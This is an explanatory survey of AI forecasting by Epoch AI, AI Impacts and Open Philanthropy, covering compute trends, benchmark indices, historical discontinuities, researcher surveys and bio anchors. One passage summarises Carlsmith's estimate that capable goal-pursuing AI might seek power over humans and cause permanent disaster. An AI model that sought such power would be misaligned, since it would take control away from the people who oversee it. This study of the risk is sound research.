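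The data limit has changed more than the others. Developers now train reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, partly on text the models generate. This eases the shortage of natural text only if the training creates new abilities. The online essay *Slowdown After 2028* cites signs that this training mostly draws out abilities the model already had. The essay projects that natural text will run out around 2027 to 2029 and that training compute will then grow three to four times more slowly.

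Nobody has yet tested the latency estimate, because if training compute keeps growing fourfold a year, the largest runs at the end of 2026 would use only about 10²⁷ FLOP. According to Longterm Wiki, another Epoch paper finds that runs become inefficient on current hardware at a much smaller scale than the latency estimate, beyond about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, because chips spend more time moving data than calculating.

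### What AI might do in 2030

Google DeepMind, a leading AI developer, commissioned Epoch's next long forecast, *AI in 2030*, which Owen (2025) summarised in *What will AI look like in 2030?* If current trends continued to 2030, developers would train the largest models with 1,000 times the compute of 2025's largest, on clusters costing more than $100 billion. Owen argued that AI companies' revenue could justify the cost because it had been tripling every year.

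The growth rates in the report are hard to reconcile. Training compute grows at least fourfold a year, but the world's stock of leading AI chips grows only 2.3-fold. In 2025 a frontier training run used about 2.5% of that stock. If runs stay the same length, five years of growth at those rates would raise the share to about 40%, the 2024 study's upper estimate of what one company could gather. If the stock instead grows 3.3-fold a year, Epoch's other estimate, the share would stay below 7%. So whether the 1,000-fold increase is feasible depends a good deal on which estimate of chip growth is right.

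Epoch AI forecast AI abilities by extrapolating the best models' scores on existing benchmarks. It expected models to solve SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, in 2026 and FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, as early as 2027. It also expected them to answer open-ended questions about biology procedures by 2030. From this it predicted that scientists in many fields would have AI assistants like those programmers already use.

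Epoch AI used software engineering as its guide and estimated that AI would eventually raise productivity by 10% to 20% within the tasks concerned. Six of seven studies of software engineering found that AI raised speed or output by 20% to 70%, but the seventh, perhaps the most careful, found a 20% slowdown. Effects outside computer-based work would take longer. Drugs that regulators approve by 2030 are already in development, so few if any will have benefited from today's AI tools.

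Owen gave no date for AGI, which the report defines as AI that can perform any cognitive task as well as a skilled human. Extrapolation works only once scores have started to rise, and they had not risen on some tasks, such as proving a substantial new theorem unaided. Epoch also did not know which weaknesses more compute would fix. It presented the forecast as a minimum that new algorithms could exceed.

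### How the capabilities index works

Benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years: the best models get nearly everything right and scores stop rising. This makes long trends hard to draw, so the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) explains the method. Google DeepMind funded the paper and its researchers helped write it, but Epoch AI holds full rights over the index.

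The method gives each model a capability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D, and a slope, α. It then assumes:

score = σ(α × (C − D))

The S-shaped function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. If the slope is 2, a model whose capability is one unit higher scores 88%, and one whose capability is two units higher scores 98%.

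A computer finds the values that best reproduce the known scores. Suppose model A has taken only an easy test and model B only a hard one. If model C has taken both, its scores show how much harder the hard test is, so the computer can compare A with B. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. Epoch now uses 41 benchmarks and sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

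Summarising a model's abilities in a single index number loses information. Claude models, for example, scored higher than the formula predicted on a coding benchmark and lower on one that uses images, while Google's Gemini models did better than predicted with images. Even so, Ho and colleagues could predict METR's time horizons from the index better than from most single benchmarks.

Equal steps on the Epoch Capabilities Index don't necessarily represent equal increases in ability, because the modelling assumptions fix the size of each step. The essay *General capability* compares the index to IQ, where going from 115 to 130 isn't necessarily the same increase in ability as going from 85 to 100. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) replaces the single number with four and adds human scores for comparison. In that version, models have passed every human group on scientific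 knowledge, but human experts still lead on fluid intelligence.

Others have also used Epoch's published code to build their own versions. According to an online reference page on Epoch AI, Anthropic uses a version with hundreds of benchmarks, most of them private, and its scores are not comparable with the public scores.

### Did progress speed up?

The best score on the index rose about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*. The claim that progress has nearly doubled in speed comes from these figures. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* links the change to reasoning models and more reinforcement learning.

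The later rate is much better established than the earlier one. Epoch's 90% interval for GPT-4, from March 2023, ran from 114.6 to 132.7. That 18-point range equals more than two years of progress at the estimated earlier rate, so the true earlier rate could be quite different. The April 2024 break comes five months before OpenAI released its first reasoning models, but a statistical method that looks for a bend in noisy data may place it some months too early or too late.

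Epoch AI tested the claim more strictly in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) by fitting eight kinds of curve to four measures of ability and checking how well each curve predicted later models. The index, METR's time horizons and a combined mathematics score all showed a speed-up. Two straight lines fitted best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, and the reasoning line rose two to three times as fast.

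A fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no speed-up. It gives models five attempts at unusual programming tasks and no outside tools. The three measures that sped up lean towards programming and mathematics, where software can check answers automatically, so developers can train models heavily by reinforcement learning. Progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up as much. The WeirdML result is weak evidence either way because it includes only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

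Progress in 2026 has continued at the faster rate without clearly accelerating further. Epoch AI measured a gain of 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. The best score rose from 155.1 in December 2025 to 162.5 in June 2026, or about 15 points a year. Epoch AI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives that OpenAI model a score of 167 in September, a rise of about 16 points a year from GPT-5's 150 thirteen months earlier.

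### When a benchmark runs out

FrontierMath shows how quickly a test can stop being a useful measure of AI ability. Epoch built it, with funding from OpenAI, from very hard mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. The hardest part, Tier 4, opened in July 2025 with 50 problems, and the best model solved about 5% of them.

In June 2026 Epoch AI released a corrected edition of FrontierMath that addressed errors in 42% of its problems, according to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026). Tier 4 now had 43 problems. GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6% of them in September and then solved the one problem that no AI had solved before, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

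The errors matter for forecasting because, as Ho and colleagues note, mistakes in an answer key can hold scores below the maximum. A trend line through the old scores therefore partly reflected those mistakes. In late 2025 they had also estimated that the hardest benchmarks were well beyond the best models. They suspected they had overestimated the difficulty, since hardly any model had yet scored well on those benchmarks. Within a year, models were scoring well on Tier 4.

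It also fell before 2027, the earliest date in *AI in 2030* for solving FrontierMath. The forecast for SWE-bench is harder to judge because Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September 2026, so a near-perfect score would no longer prove much.

Epoch has responded by adding harder tests. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced 13 new benchmarks in July, seven of which feed the index. The difficulty estimates for those tests will have the same weakness until models begin to score well on them.

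### GATE, a model of the economy

The 2024 study gave one reason to expect investment to continue. The world pays workers about $60 trillion a year, so AI that could replace them would justify trillions of dollars in spending. GATE, which Ege Erdil, Andrei Potlogea and colleagues at Epoch published in 2025, builds this incentive into a simulation of the whole economy. Its inputs include the cost and performance of chips, how fast software improves, and the effective compute needed to automate all work.

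In the simulation, investors spend part of the economy's output on chips and software research. This raises effective compute, which lets AI do a larger share of tasks. Output then rises, partly because people move to the remaining tasks, and investors have more to spend in the next round.

An extreme case shows why the loop can speed up. Suppose an economy needs every task in fixed proportions and has plenty of chips. When AI does half the tasks, the same workers can do twice as much of the other half, so output doubles. When AI does 90%, output reaches ten times its original level. Most of the growth comes late, and any task AI can't do limits total output.

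Erdil and colleagues offer GATE as a way to explore scenarios, not as a dated forecast. The simulation's results depend on how much compute full automation takes, which has to be estimated separately. Epoch AI notes in *AI in 2030* that estimates based on the human brain or evolution differ widely.

### Disagreement among the staff

Epoch's researchers draw different conclusions from the same data. In the Epoch AI podcast *AI in 2040*, Sevilla, Epoch's director, and Yafah Edelman, its head of data and trends, argue that people should by default expect the next 15 years to be "wild". They discuss whether AI will solve the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics, within five years.

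Erdil has been more cautious. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025), published in Epoch's newsletter, he doubted that better software alone could set off a rapid acceleration, because AI research also needs compute for experiments. On Dwarkesh Patel's podcast that April, he and Tamay Besiroglu, who also worked on GATE, gave timelines of 2045 or later. Both were leaving Epoch to found Mechanize.

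They also differ on where the effects will come from. Owen's *AI in 2030* focuses on scientific research, which several AI companies have made an explicit goal. Erdil and Matthew Barnett had argued in the newsletter that most of AI's value would come from automating ordinary work across the economy. Owen links to their article and calls such arguments credible.

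## What does AI Impacts learn from the history of technology?

Epoch AI's method assumes that a trend will continue unless something stops it. A single invention can also break a trend by bringing decades of progress at once. AI Impacts, which Katja Grace co-founded, has searched the history of technology to find out how often this happens.

AI Impacts has always been small. *New funding for AI Impacts* (Grace, 2015) announced two grants totalling $58,010, enough for one part-time researcher until September 2016. In October 2023 it had four full-time staff, including its director, the physicist Rick Korzekwa. By late November 2026 it listed only two support staff besides Grace, and no director. AI Impacts works from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI.

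### Why sudden jumps matter

AI Impacts calls progress a discontinuity when it arrives far earlier than the previous trend would predict. If AI made such a jump, one company or country might gain a decisive advantage, and a single release could matter more than all the earlier ones. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) adds that extending today's trends would then give a poor estimate of when human-level AI will arrive, so researchers should work instead on how to prepare and what warning signs to expect.

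People who study AI risk disagree about how likely a jump in AI progress is. AI Impacts therefore looked for a base rate, meaning how often such jumps happen in technology generally, which forecasters could adjust for anything special about AI.

### Turning a jump into years

Between 2015 and 2019, contributors collected around ninety suggestions of technologies that might have improved abruptly. They asked on Facebook and Quora and searched Google Images for graphs with abrupt rises (AI Impacts, 2019). AI Impacts also paid for good examples, with bounties of $50 to $500 according to Discover. The researchers needed a metric with historical data for each technology they chose. For the cotton gin, a machine that takes the seeds out of cotton, they used the pounds of cotton one person could clean in a day.

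They then went through each metric's history record by record. At each new record, a researcher judged whether earlier progress looked linear (the same amount each year) or exponential (the same percentage each year), and when that pattern had begun. The yearly rate was the average between the first and last points of the pattern. The size of the jump followed from a short formula:

jump in years = (progress since the last record ÷ yearly rate) − years since the last record

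Suppose a measure has been rising by 2 units a year and a new invention raises it by 240 units, which is 120 years of progress at the old rate. If the previous record was five years old, AI Impacts researchers would subtract those five years and record a jump of 115 years. They called a jump of at least 10 years substantial and one of at least 100 years large.

Because of the subtraction, a field that makes no progress for a century and then catches up with its earlier trend in one step counts as having no discontinuity, though people living through that step might well consider it one.

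The choice between an exponential and a linear trend can greatly change how many years of progress a jump is worth, most clearly for nuclear weapons. According to Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, explosives went from about 0.5 to 2 times the power of TNT by weight over roughly a thousand years, and the first nuclear weapons reached about 4,500 times. On an exponential trend, explosive power doubled every 500 years, so the roughly 11 doublings from 2 to 4,500 would be worth some 5,600 years. On a linear trend of 1.5 units per thousand years, the same jump would be worth 3 million years. AI Impacts' own estimate is about 7,000 years.

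Finally, a researcher decided whether each jump was "robust", meaning that it clearly departed from an established trend. A point well above a noisy or patchy record isn't very surprising, because nobody could have confidently predicted where it would fall.

### What the search found

AI Impacts examined 38 trends in about 21 areas and found 88 substantial jumps, 39 of them large. Only 14 of the large jumps were robust, and ten events produced all 14.

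| Event | Metric | Years of progress gained |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, Egypt, about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | More than 1,000 |
| SS Great Eastern, a 19th-century steamship | Ship size | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph cable, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
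| Paris Gun, First World War | Altitude reached by a man-made object | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of carrying a military payload across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, New York | Longest bridge span | More than 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | About 7,000 |
| First intercontinental ballistic missile, 1957 | Speed of carrying a military payload across the Atlantic | About 500 |
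| The superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Highest superconducting temperature | 140 |

Superconductors are materials that lose all electrical resistance below a certain temperature. The highest known such temperature had been rising by 0.41 kelvin a year. It then rose from roughly 30 kelvin in 1986 to over 90 in 1987, a gain that would have taken more than a century at the old rate.

Thirty-two percent of the trends had at least one large robust jump. In the average trend, these jumps accounted for 14% of all progress and had a 0.1% chance of occurring in any given year. Grace concluded that they were "more common than I thought previously (though still not that common)".

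When a forecaster applies these rates to AI, the result depends on whether they use the rate per year or per record. A 0.1% chance each year comes to about 2% over twenty years. AI Impacts also calculated that 1.4% of new records were large robust jumps, which would imply a 25% chance over twenty years if AI set one new record a year. Rates per year are low partly because several trends include thousands of years of sparse ancient data. Rates per record avoid that problem, but they depend on how often people take measurements.

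Grace also noticed that 15 of the 38 trends had a sharp change in their rate of growth, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a jump. For example, the superconductor temperature record rose 5.7 kelvin a year after 1987, about fourteen times as fast as before. She called the pattern a quick observation that needed checking. If it holds, a forecaster who sees AI jump ahead should expect fast progress to continue rather than return to the old pace.

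### Weaknesses of the method

AI Impacts acknowledges that its sample is skewed. Its researchers picked trends in which they suspected a jump, so a typical trend probably has fewer jumps, and AI Impacts offers its frequencies only as a loose upper bound. The researchers also followed some trends for only part of their history and may have missed jumps, which is a smaller error in the other direction.

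Whether a technology shows a jump also depends on the metric. The first telegraph cable took 16 hours to carry 98 words. It was a huge advance for a message of 140 characters, but a ship would have been faster for anything longer than about 1,400 words. Nuclear weapons made explosives thousands of times more powerful for their weight, but AI Impacts found no clear evidence that they were a cheaper way to produce an explosion. Measures of a single product feature, such as a ship's size, averaged 4.6 jumps per trend, while all other metrics averaged 0.7. Jumps seem to be rarer in measures that are closer to what people want from a technology.

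The size of the Great Eastern's jump depends heavily on the assumed trend. The jump is 400 years if ship size had been growing exponentially. But the Royal Navy ships that AI Impacts used for comparison had been growing along a steeper curve, which pointed to infinitely large ships in the late 1860s. Measured against that curve, the Great Eastern was only 11 to 13 years early. Ships did not keep growing along that curve, and by many measures no one built one larger than the Great Eastern for forty years.

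A technology can cause a jump in a metric without having much effect on the world. The Great Eastern never filled its cargo holds and lost money for years. The Paris Gun shot shells 25 miles high, but it was too inaccurate to hit anything smaller than a city, and the Germans used it mainly to frighten Parisians. Other inventions changed a great deal but barely show up as jumps. Penicillin caused no sudden drop in American deaths from syphilis, which were already falling fast. The clearest effect of the printing press was faster growth in the number of books produced in Western Europe, which had been doubling every 104 years and began to double every 43.

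Measuring jumps in years of progress is a problem for AI, because ten years of progress is far more in a fast-moving field than in shipbuilding. Epoch's capabilities index rose about 8 points a year before April 2024, so a ten-year jump at that rate would be about 80 points, more than twice the 37 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-6 Astra. An AI model could therefore surprise everyone without coming close to AI Impacts' threshold. The study found no substantial jump in its two AI trends, computer chess and image recognition. In image recognition, the 2012 neural network AlexNet was only a few years ahead of the previous trend, and the record was very short.

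### Would AI be an exception?

AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018) reviews reasons to think that human-level AI would be more likely than other technologies to advance in sudden jumps. It finds none of them compelling but treats the question as open.

One argument from evolution is that a small improvement in a brain might bring a huge gain in ability, since humans achieve vastly more than other apes despite having split from them recently in evolutionary terms. AI Impacts replies that evolution wasn't selecting for science or engineering, and that developers who aim directly at such skills would probably build many intermediate systems first. Human success may also owe more to language and shared knowledge than to individual intelligence.

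Another argument for a jump, that a company with one human-level system can quickly run a huge number of copies, applies to all software. A new audio player spreads to millions of computers without causing a jump, because each copy replaces a player that was only slightly worse. Copying would therefore amplify a jump that had already happened, but could not cause one.

This reply is weaker when a technology has to pass a threshold before anyone can use it. Aeroplanes improved for 16 years without affecting the record for crossing the Atlantic, because none could fly the roughly 1,600 miles in one go. Once one could, the record reflected all the gains in speed since 1903 at once. AI might be similar if a company can't hand over a job until the system does every part of it reliably. AI Impacts expects the effect to be smaller, since people can use an imperfect system alongside their own work,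 as drivers do with satellite navigation.

Forecasters may be able to predict this kind of jump. Grace points out that anyone tracking rocket speeds in the 1950s could have foreseen that missiles would abruptly overtake planes once missiles had the range. The equivalent for AI is to track the separate skills a job requires.

The base rate of discontinuities is less relevant to the argument that AI will speed up AI research, which will speed up progress further. Such a feedback loop could transform the world quickly without any single step far above the trend. AI Impacts replied that feedback loops are common but very rarely become dominant, and that it knew of no strong reason to expect this one to differ. Its counts of discontinuities can't settle the question, because the researchers adjusted the expected trend as growth accelerated.

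### Technologies people declined to pursue

AI Impacts has also studied whether people always build what they can. Its technological temptations project covers technologies that societies had reasons to pursue but chose not to (AI Impacts, 2024).

One well-documented refusal is enough to disprove the claim that somebody will always build a profitable technology. But it is weak evidence about how likely governments or companies are to hold back AI, because researchers went looking for refusals, just as they did for jumps. It is also hard to tell restraint from lack of interest. Grace suspects that a gun with the Paris Gun's reach was feasible for some time before anyone thought it worth building. It is similarly hard to judge from history whether attempts to make a technology safer worked, because nobody can observe what would have happened without them.

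### Asking the researchers

AI Impacts is best known for its surveys of AI researchers. The main timing question is about high-level machine intelligence, meaning unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

| Answers collected | Respondents | Year with a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 |
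| October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 |

AI Impacts published its latest survey results only in September 2026, and *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), from the Hungarian business news site Portfolio, describes them in detail. The team wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals, and 10% responded, compared with 15% in the 2023 survey.

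AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which Grace wrote in October 2025, explains the survey's design. The invitation mentions only "the future of AI progress", so that people worried about catastrophe have no special reason to take part. Respondents get about $50. Software gives each question to a random group of respondents, which lets the team ask more questions and test several wordings of the same one.

The survey's forecasts depend heavily on how the question is worded. Some people are asked when machines will be able to do every task, and others when it will be possible to automate every occupation fully. In the latest edition, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance of the second by 2098, 56 years later than the first. Since jobs consist of tasks, it is hard to see why the true dates should be so far apart. According to the survey report, the reason for the gap is unclear, though differences in definition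 and wording may be part of it. Changes between editions are easier to interpret because the questions stay almost identical. Between 2023 and 2024 the date for tasks moved five years earlier, and the date for occupations moved 18 years earlier, from 2116. Researchers seem to expect powerful AI sooner than they did, even if neither date deserves much trust.

The published years also depend on statistical choices. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. Analysts fit a curve to each person's answers and then combine the curves, and both steps require judgement. Suppose three researchers put the 50% point at 2035, 2040 and 2100. The middle answer is 2040 and the average is 2058, and both are valid summaries.

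The surveys also ask about the chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer to the general question was 5% in 2023 and 10% in the latest survey. Critics have suspected that worried researchers are more likely to respond, and Scientific American covered the 2023 results under the title *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Grace replies that respondents who had thought little or not at all about smarter-than-human machines gave the same 5% median in 2023. This is good evidence that a worried minority didn't produce the figure, though we still don't know what the 85% who never responded believe.

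Karanam reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that a University College London team surveyed more than 4,000 researchers, and only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when they could write in any answer. This may be consistent with the results above, since someone can put the chance of catastrophe at 10% and still worry more about misinformation or jobs.

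Grace says there is little reason to think the researchers' forecasts are highly reliable, and treats them as rough estimates. The latest survey probably underrepresents staff at the leading AI companies, since those companies now publish less in the places from which AI Impacts draws its sample. Its answers were 21 months old when they were published, so they don't reflect anything that happened in AI during 2025 or 2026.

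## Why did Open Philanthropy write its own AI forecasts?

AI Impacts asks researchers for their opinions, and the answers can shift by decades depending on how the questions are worded. Open Philanthropy wanted more reliable forecasts because it had a lot of money to allocate. *Biological Anchors*, Scott Alexander's 2022 review on Astral Codex Ten, put Open Philanthropy's resources at $20 billion, probably most of the money in AI safety. How much of its money should go to AI depended on when powerful AI would arrive and how dangerous it would be. Karnofsky wrote in 2016 that AI risk would probably have been a focus area anyway, but that he could give it such high priority only because of his forecast for 2036.

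The foundation called its long staff reports on such questions "worldview investigations", and most took over a year. Together they address a series of linked questions: how much computing a brain does, when a developer could afford to train something comparable, how fast AI would then improve, and whether people would keep control of it.

### From the brain to a date

Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 report used four methods to estimate the computing power needed to match the brain, according to Open Philanthropy's *Key Writings on AI Development From Our Staff*. That gives a speed, in FLOP per second, but a forecast requires the total FLOP for a training run.

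Ajeya Cotra estimated the total in a report from the same year. She considered a single AI model that would be transformative once many copies of it were running. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* (2022) explains that she first estimated how much compute it would take to train such a model with 2020 algorithms, then how much compute a developer could buy in each later year.

Nobody knew how much compute it would take to train a generally intelligent AI, but the human brain shows that general intelligence is possible. Cotra therefore estimated how much computation went into "training" a brain. She counted this in several ways, which she called biological anchors.

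The lifetime anchor estimates the computation one brain performs from birth to age 32. If a brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, the total is about 10²⁴ FLOP, because 32 years is about a billion seconds. Cotra's median was much higher, about 10²⁸, partly because machines tend to be less efficient than their natural counterparts. A low figure would also have implied that existing AI systems might be transformative, which they plainly weren't.

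The evolution anchor counts the computation of all nervous systems since the first neurons. Cotra assumed that about 10²¹ ancestors were alive at any time and that each computed as much as a nematode worm, which gives about 10⁴¹ FLOP. The genome anchor assumes a model with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, about 750 million.

The other three anchors describe an ordinary neural network that does as much arithmetic as a brain to process the same amount of material. They differ in the horizon, which is how much material the model must process before its trainers can tell whether a change made it better or worse. That might be a few seconds of reading for a true-or-false question about a sentence, but it could be months for running a company. The short horizon is up to about 17 minutes of human-speed material, the medium one up to 12 days and the long one up to 32 years. Cotra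 called the horizon her largest source of uncertainty.

| Anchor | Median FLOP with 2020 algorithms | Weight | Time for better algorithms to halve the requirement | Most that algorithms could ever save |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% | 3.5 years | 100 times |
| Short horizon | 10³² | 15% | 3 years | 100 times |
| Genome | 10³³ | 10% | 3 years | 1,000 times |
| Medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% | 2 years | 1,000 times |
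| Long horizon | 10³⁷ | 20% | 2 years | 10,000 times |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% | 2 years | 100,000 times |
| More than any of these | – | 10% | – | – |

The medians are from Epoch AI's summary. Cotra's own text rounds some of them differently, by up to a factor of ten.

Cotra then estimated what developers could afford. She assumed that the most expensive training run of 2025 would cost $1 billion, and that spending would double every two years until it reached 1% of the largest economy's output. She also assumed that the price of compute would halve every 2.5 years.

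The model gave an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. Its median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* lists the chances by 2036 as 18% on her best guess, 2% on her conservative settings and 45% on her aggressive ones. She thought the model's probabilities were too high for the early years, when regulation or other obstacles could get in the way, and too low for later decades, when researchers might have found other routes to transformative AI.

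### How a growth rate moves the date

Under the medium-horizon anchor, which has the most weight, a transformative model would need 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP with 2020 algorithms, or about 5 × 10³³ after five years of algorithmic improvement. The lower figure is about 13 million times the 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP that $1 billion would buy in 2025 at Cotra's assumed price.

Each year, spending grows by a factor of 1.41, a dollar buys 1.32 times as much compute, and better algorithms cut the compute required by a factor of 1.41. The gap therefore shrinks by a factor of about 2.6 a year (1.41 × 1.32 × 1.41) and closes after 17 years, in 2042.

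If algorithms instead became three times as efficient every year and the other two rates stayed the same, the gap would shrink by a factor of 5.6 each year and close in about 2034, eight years earlier.

But Cotra's limit on algorithmic progress would cancel this gain. For this anchor she assumed that algorithms could reduce the requirement by a factor of 1,000 at most, to 3 × 10³¹ FLOP. Algorithms reach that limit around 2040 at her rate and around 2030 at the faster rate, but either way developers can't afford 3 × 10³¹ FLOP until about 2043. Correcting her rate of algorithmic progress therefore won't change this part of the forecast without also raising the limit.

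### Priors, growth and takeoff

Tom Davidson tested the timeline with a different method in his 2021 report on "semi-informative priors". He treated AGI as one ambitious research goal among many and estimated its chances from the history of other technologies, adjusting for growth in researchers' time and compute. He put the chance of AGI at 8% by 2036, less than half of Cotra's best guess, and about 20% by 2100, about a quarter of hers. The foundation's staff had therefore published two very different forecasts for the century, although both gave a real chance of powerful AI within fifteen years.

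Davidson's other 2021 report examined how much was at stake for economic growth. The richest economies have grown by about 2% a year since 1900, and he found it plausible that AI able to replace workers in most jobs could raise this tenfold by 2100. That would cut the time an economy takes to double from 35 years to less than four.

His 2023 report was about takeoff speed, the time AI takes to go from being able to do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to being able to do all of them. His best guess, given on Coefficient Giving's site, is that AI that can do all of these tasks needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI that can do 20%. At the 2.5-fold annual growth his model started from, that increase would take ten years. The model's median is only three years, because as AI takes over more tasks, it speeds up research on chips and software, and investors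 spend more.

The estimate is very sensitive to its inputs. In an early version, aggressive assumptions gave a takeoff of six months and conservative ones gave 16 years. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, AI in the model becomes significantly superhuman within a year of full automation. Davidson also took his estimate of the compute needed for AGI mostly from Cotra, so any error in her anchors carries over into his dates.

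### Would people lose control?

In his 2021 report on power-seeking AI, Carlsmith asked whether people would build highly capable AI systems that pursue goals, whether such systems would seek power over humans, and whether this could end in permanent disaster. He gave each step a probability, assuming the earlier steps had happened, and multiplied these to get about a 5% chance of such a disaster. Professional forecasters later gave their own probabilities for the same steps.

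Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), called this a "multiple stage fallacy". A person who splits an event into six steps and cautiously gives each one 60% ends up with less than 5%, even if the event seemed likely at first. Multiplying is correct if each probability assumes that the earlier steps happened, but people can find this hard to imagine and give later steps numbers that are too low. Splitting the argument at least lets critics see which step to dispute.

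### How outsiders checked the work

Staff published their reasoning at length. Cotra's report ran to more than 200 pages and came with code and a spreadsheet, so readers could put in their own numbers. When she released it in a 2020 post, *Draft report on AI timelines*, she warned that many inputs were uncertain and that the conclusions were not the foundation's "institutional view". Open Philanthropy later said that it had no such view on AI.

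Some of the outside reviews are public too. Davidson's report on growth links to economists' reviews, including his exchanges with sceptical economists. In his *Takeoff speeds report*, he thanks Epoch's staff for programming the takeoff model and Yudkowsky, among others, for feedback.

One of the model's programmers recalls that the basic argument was in a spreadsheet by December 2021, and that Davidson spent the next year adding features, answering feedback and testing the results. He published in January 2023, two months after ChatGPT came out. The extra year probably improved the model, but people who relied on the foundation's published work did not have the model's shorter timeline during that year.

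In 2023 the foundation also held an AI Worldviews Contest, inviting outsiders to write essays on when AGI might come and how dangerous it would be. It announced the winners that September. The main changes in the staff's published dates came earlier, so the contest can't explain them. Cotra had moved her median to 2040 in August 2022, and Davidson's takeoff model was already out.

### The objections

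The most basic objection came from Yudkowsky, who argued in a 2021 essay on "biology-inspired" timelines that engineers reach their goals by different means from nature, so the computation a brain or evolution used doesn't tell us what a machine will need. He thought nobody knew the answer, but if he had to guess, he would say Cotra's dates were too late.

Karnofsky replied that much of this criticism attacked assumptions the report didn't make. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he agreed with most of the weaknesses that critics had raised but still found the method useful for setting limits. Training one enormous model is a crude way to build transformative AI, so the date when it becomes affordable is a rough upper limit on when transformative AI will arrive. Other defenders point to technologies that have both natural and artificial versions. If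 the gap in efficiency between the two is similar across many fields, the brain can help in forecasting AI. One defender admits that the evidence for this pattern is "very small and fragile", resting largely on an eight-page document.

Some critics thought Cotra had exaggerated the role of compute, since a developer also needs researchers, experiments and a workable way to train an AI on the right tasks. Defenders answered that her model treats compute as the bottleneck, not the only ingredient, and that a company spending billions on compute can probably afford the rest. This answer is convincing for staff, but less so for training methods that nobody has invented yet.

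*XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares Cotra's forecasts with those of superforecasters in the 2022 tournament. Cotra forecast a $1 billion training run in 2025, while the superforecasters' answers implied about $35 million, with spending doubling only every 8.4 years. Epoch later estimated that OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, cost about $400 million to train. By that estimate, Cotra's forecast was too high by a factor of 2.5 and the superforecasters' was too low by a factor of 11.

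Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led *AI 2027*, liked the framework but disagreed with the inputs. He compared it to a climate model rather than a line drawn through past temperatures, and thought everyone should start from it. When he put his own values into Cotra's spreadsheet, he got a median of about 2030. Yudkowsky objected that if the same spreadsheet can give either 2030 or 2050, people are choosing inputs to fit their intuition. Kokotajlo replied that working with the model had changed his intuition. Both can be right, because the spreadsheet shows which inputs separate 2030 from 2050 but not which inputs are correct.

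### The look back

In February 2026 Scott Alexander revisited the report in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* He judged that Cotra's framework had held up very well. AI had improved mainly because companies trained models with far more compute, and researchers could still measure better algorithms as a multiplier on that compute. But he thought a median in the 2050s no longer looked plausible.

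The main evidence is a comparison with Epoch's data in John Crox's *Takeoff speeds update* (2025). In Davidson's original model, effective compute grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year, while Epoch's figures implied a factor of about 12. Alexander, using a slightly lower Epoch total of 10.7, attributed most of the error to algorithms. Cotra had expected them to improve by about 30% a year, while Epoch estimated 200%.

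Her main source was a 2020 image recognition study by Hernandez and Brown. It found that matching AlexNet's score took about 44 times less compute in 2019 than in 2012, which meant the requirement had halved every 16 months. Cotra assumed a slower rate because she thought progress on a narrow test would overstate progress on a transformative model. Later research suggested instead that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks, where there is more room for improvement, and matching AlexNet had become an easy one. Even without Cotra's adjustment, the study implied that efficiency grew only about 1.7 times a year, well short of Epoch's figure of three times. Cotra had warned readers that she had "spent the least time thinking about algorithmic progress."

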